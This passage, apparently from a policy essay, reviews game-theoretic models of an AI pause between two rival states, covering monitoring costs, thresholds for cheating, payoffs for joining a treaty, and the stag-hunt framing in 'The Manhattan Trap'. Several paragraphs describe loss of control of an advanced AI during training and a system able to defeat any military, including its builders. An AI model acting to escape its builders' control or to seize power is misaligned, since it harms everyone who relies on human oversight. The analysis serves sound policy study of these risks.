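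In the model, each country's computing power doubles every six months, and its research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore runs faster. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, although the visible gap between the countries would not have changed. The leader would have that long to discover the cheating and respond.

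Gan scores the outcome for each country as 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond, but only 1 if the other catches it in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 per cent. As the time to respond shrinks, keeping that chance at 32 per cent takes more monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring.

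| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost (a race pays 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement not worthwhile from the start. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months.

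Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model assumes alarms are never false, leaves out the military secrets that inspections might reveal, and treats being overtaken as decisive. Yet in the same simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, even if the follower cheated from the first day.

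The general result is more reliable than the dates because it depends only on computing power continuing to grow. A treaty that also limited processors would slow the follower's secret programme, and one that stopped computing power from growing would keep the leader's response time from shrinking. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in agreements that only monitor processors, because both countries could immediately turn large stocks of them to the forbidden work if the agreement collapsed. Hardware that blocked this work would reduce the danger, but a state that found a way around the block would gain a bigger head start because its rival's processors would still be restricted.

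Gan's model gives mixed support to the plan of widening the lead before negotiating. An advantage in computing power gives the leader more time to respond. A follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. But a country that expects to do badly in a race has less to gain from an agreement that preserves the existing balance. In the main example, each country expects half the control over the outcome of a race. If the leader expects more than half, the follower is more tempted to cheat. The agreement lasts 10.8 months if the leader expects 55 per cent, and only 2.9 months if it expects 60 per cent.

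### Would a leader sign?

Aarne and Petrie also ask when a state would join an agreement at all. They set the value of an agreement at 1 and count both losing the race and a catastrophe as 0. If W is the value of winning, r the risk that a race ends in catastrophe and p the state's chance of winning otherwise, the state should join when

W × (1 − r) × p < 1.

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, so a state should join if its chance of winning is below 74 per cent. They say that a leader with an 80 per cent chance might still join, given plausible values. It would not join with the values in their example, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, compared with 1 for joining. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or valued winning at less than about 1.39.

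The paper also contains a slip that makes agreement look harder than it is. It says a state should cooperate, whatever its chance of winning, if r is above 1/W (67 per cent in the example), but the inequality gives 1 − 1/W (33 per cent).

The weaker country could also offer concessions to bring the leader into the treaty. In the model, the leader expects 1.08 from a race and the follower only 0.27, so the follower could give up much of the 1 it would get from the treaty and still prefer it to a race. This supports negotiating from strength. But Gan's example suggests that a follower with worse terms would need to be watched more closely.

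Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. Counting defeat as better than catastrophe raises the value of racing, so a leader may be harder to persuade than their formula implies.

### The risk of building the system first

Building a weapon to trade it away usually cost money, and deploying it could make a crisis more dangerous. With advanced AI, the builders may lose control of the system while training or testing it, before their government has traded anything.

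In the earlier bargaining example, the case most favourable to building left A with 6 after paying for its weapon, compared with 5 if it had never built. Suppose that building also carries a risk of a disaster that would reduce A's 7 from the treaty to 0. A one-in-seven risk would cancel the gain from building. If the disaster would instead turn the 7 into minus 100, a risk of just under 1 per cent would be enough.

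Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such risks change the kind of game the two countries are playing. A system able to defeat any military could also defeat the country that built it. They think it could give a decisive advantage only by improving too quickly for rivals to keep up or intervene, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the builders kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their government. Secrecy does not solve the problem, because a rival that can steal the work will keep up, and one that cannot has more reason to attack.

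Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. By their reasoning, a country that builds alone should get 2 and its rival 0, although their printed table swaps these two payoffs. A country should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, compared with more than one in two in the stag hunt based on the earlier bargaining example. This low threshold is why they think imperfect verification could be enough.

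Greater danger can also make an agreement harder to enforce. Gan finds that if a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart its own programme, so the follower has no reason to fear a response. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

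Katzke and Futerman also show when a government would still build. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese system below 10 per cent.

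Supporters of racing can answer that the risk of losing control is manageable. If it were only 1 per cent, holding back would be safer only if inspections made a secret Chinese system extremely unlikely. Others think Chinese dominance would be worse than the risk of building, and if they also expect Beijing to cheat, they have a consistent reason to build first. Katzke and Futerman quote Aschenbrenner's prediction that countries with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it, and a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

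Gan's simulations give some support to Aschenbrenner's further claim that a lead gives its owner time to be careful. In the assumed scenario, a race between the two countries has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent when both countries pause for that long.

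But those figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's system. If the follower still completes its own, the chance of catastrophe after the leader's pause is 94 per cent. Even a two-year pause by both countries leaves it at 79 per cent. In these simulations, a lead makes the world much safer only if the leader can stop its rival's programme, and a rival that expected to be stopped would have a reason to attack first.
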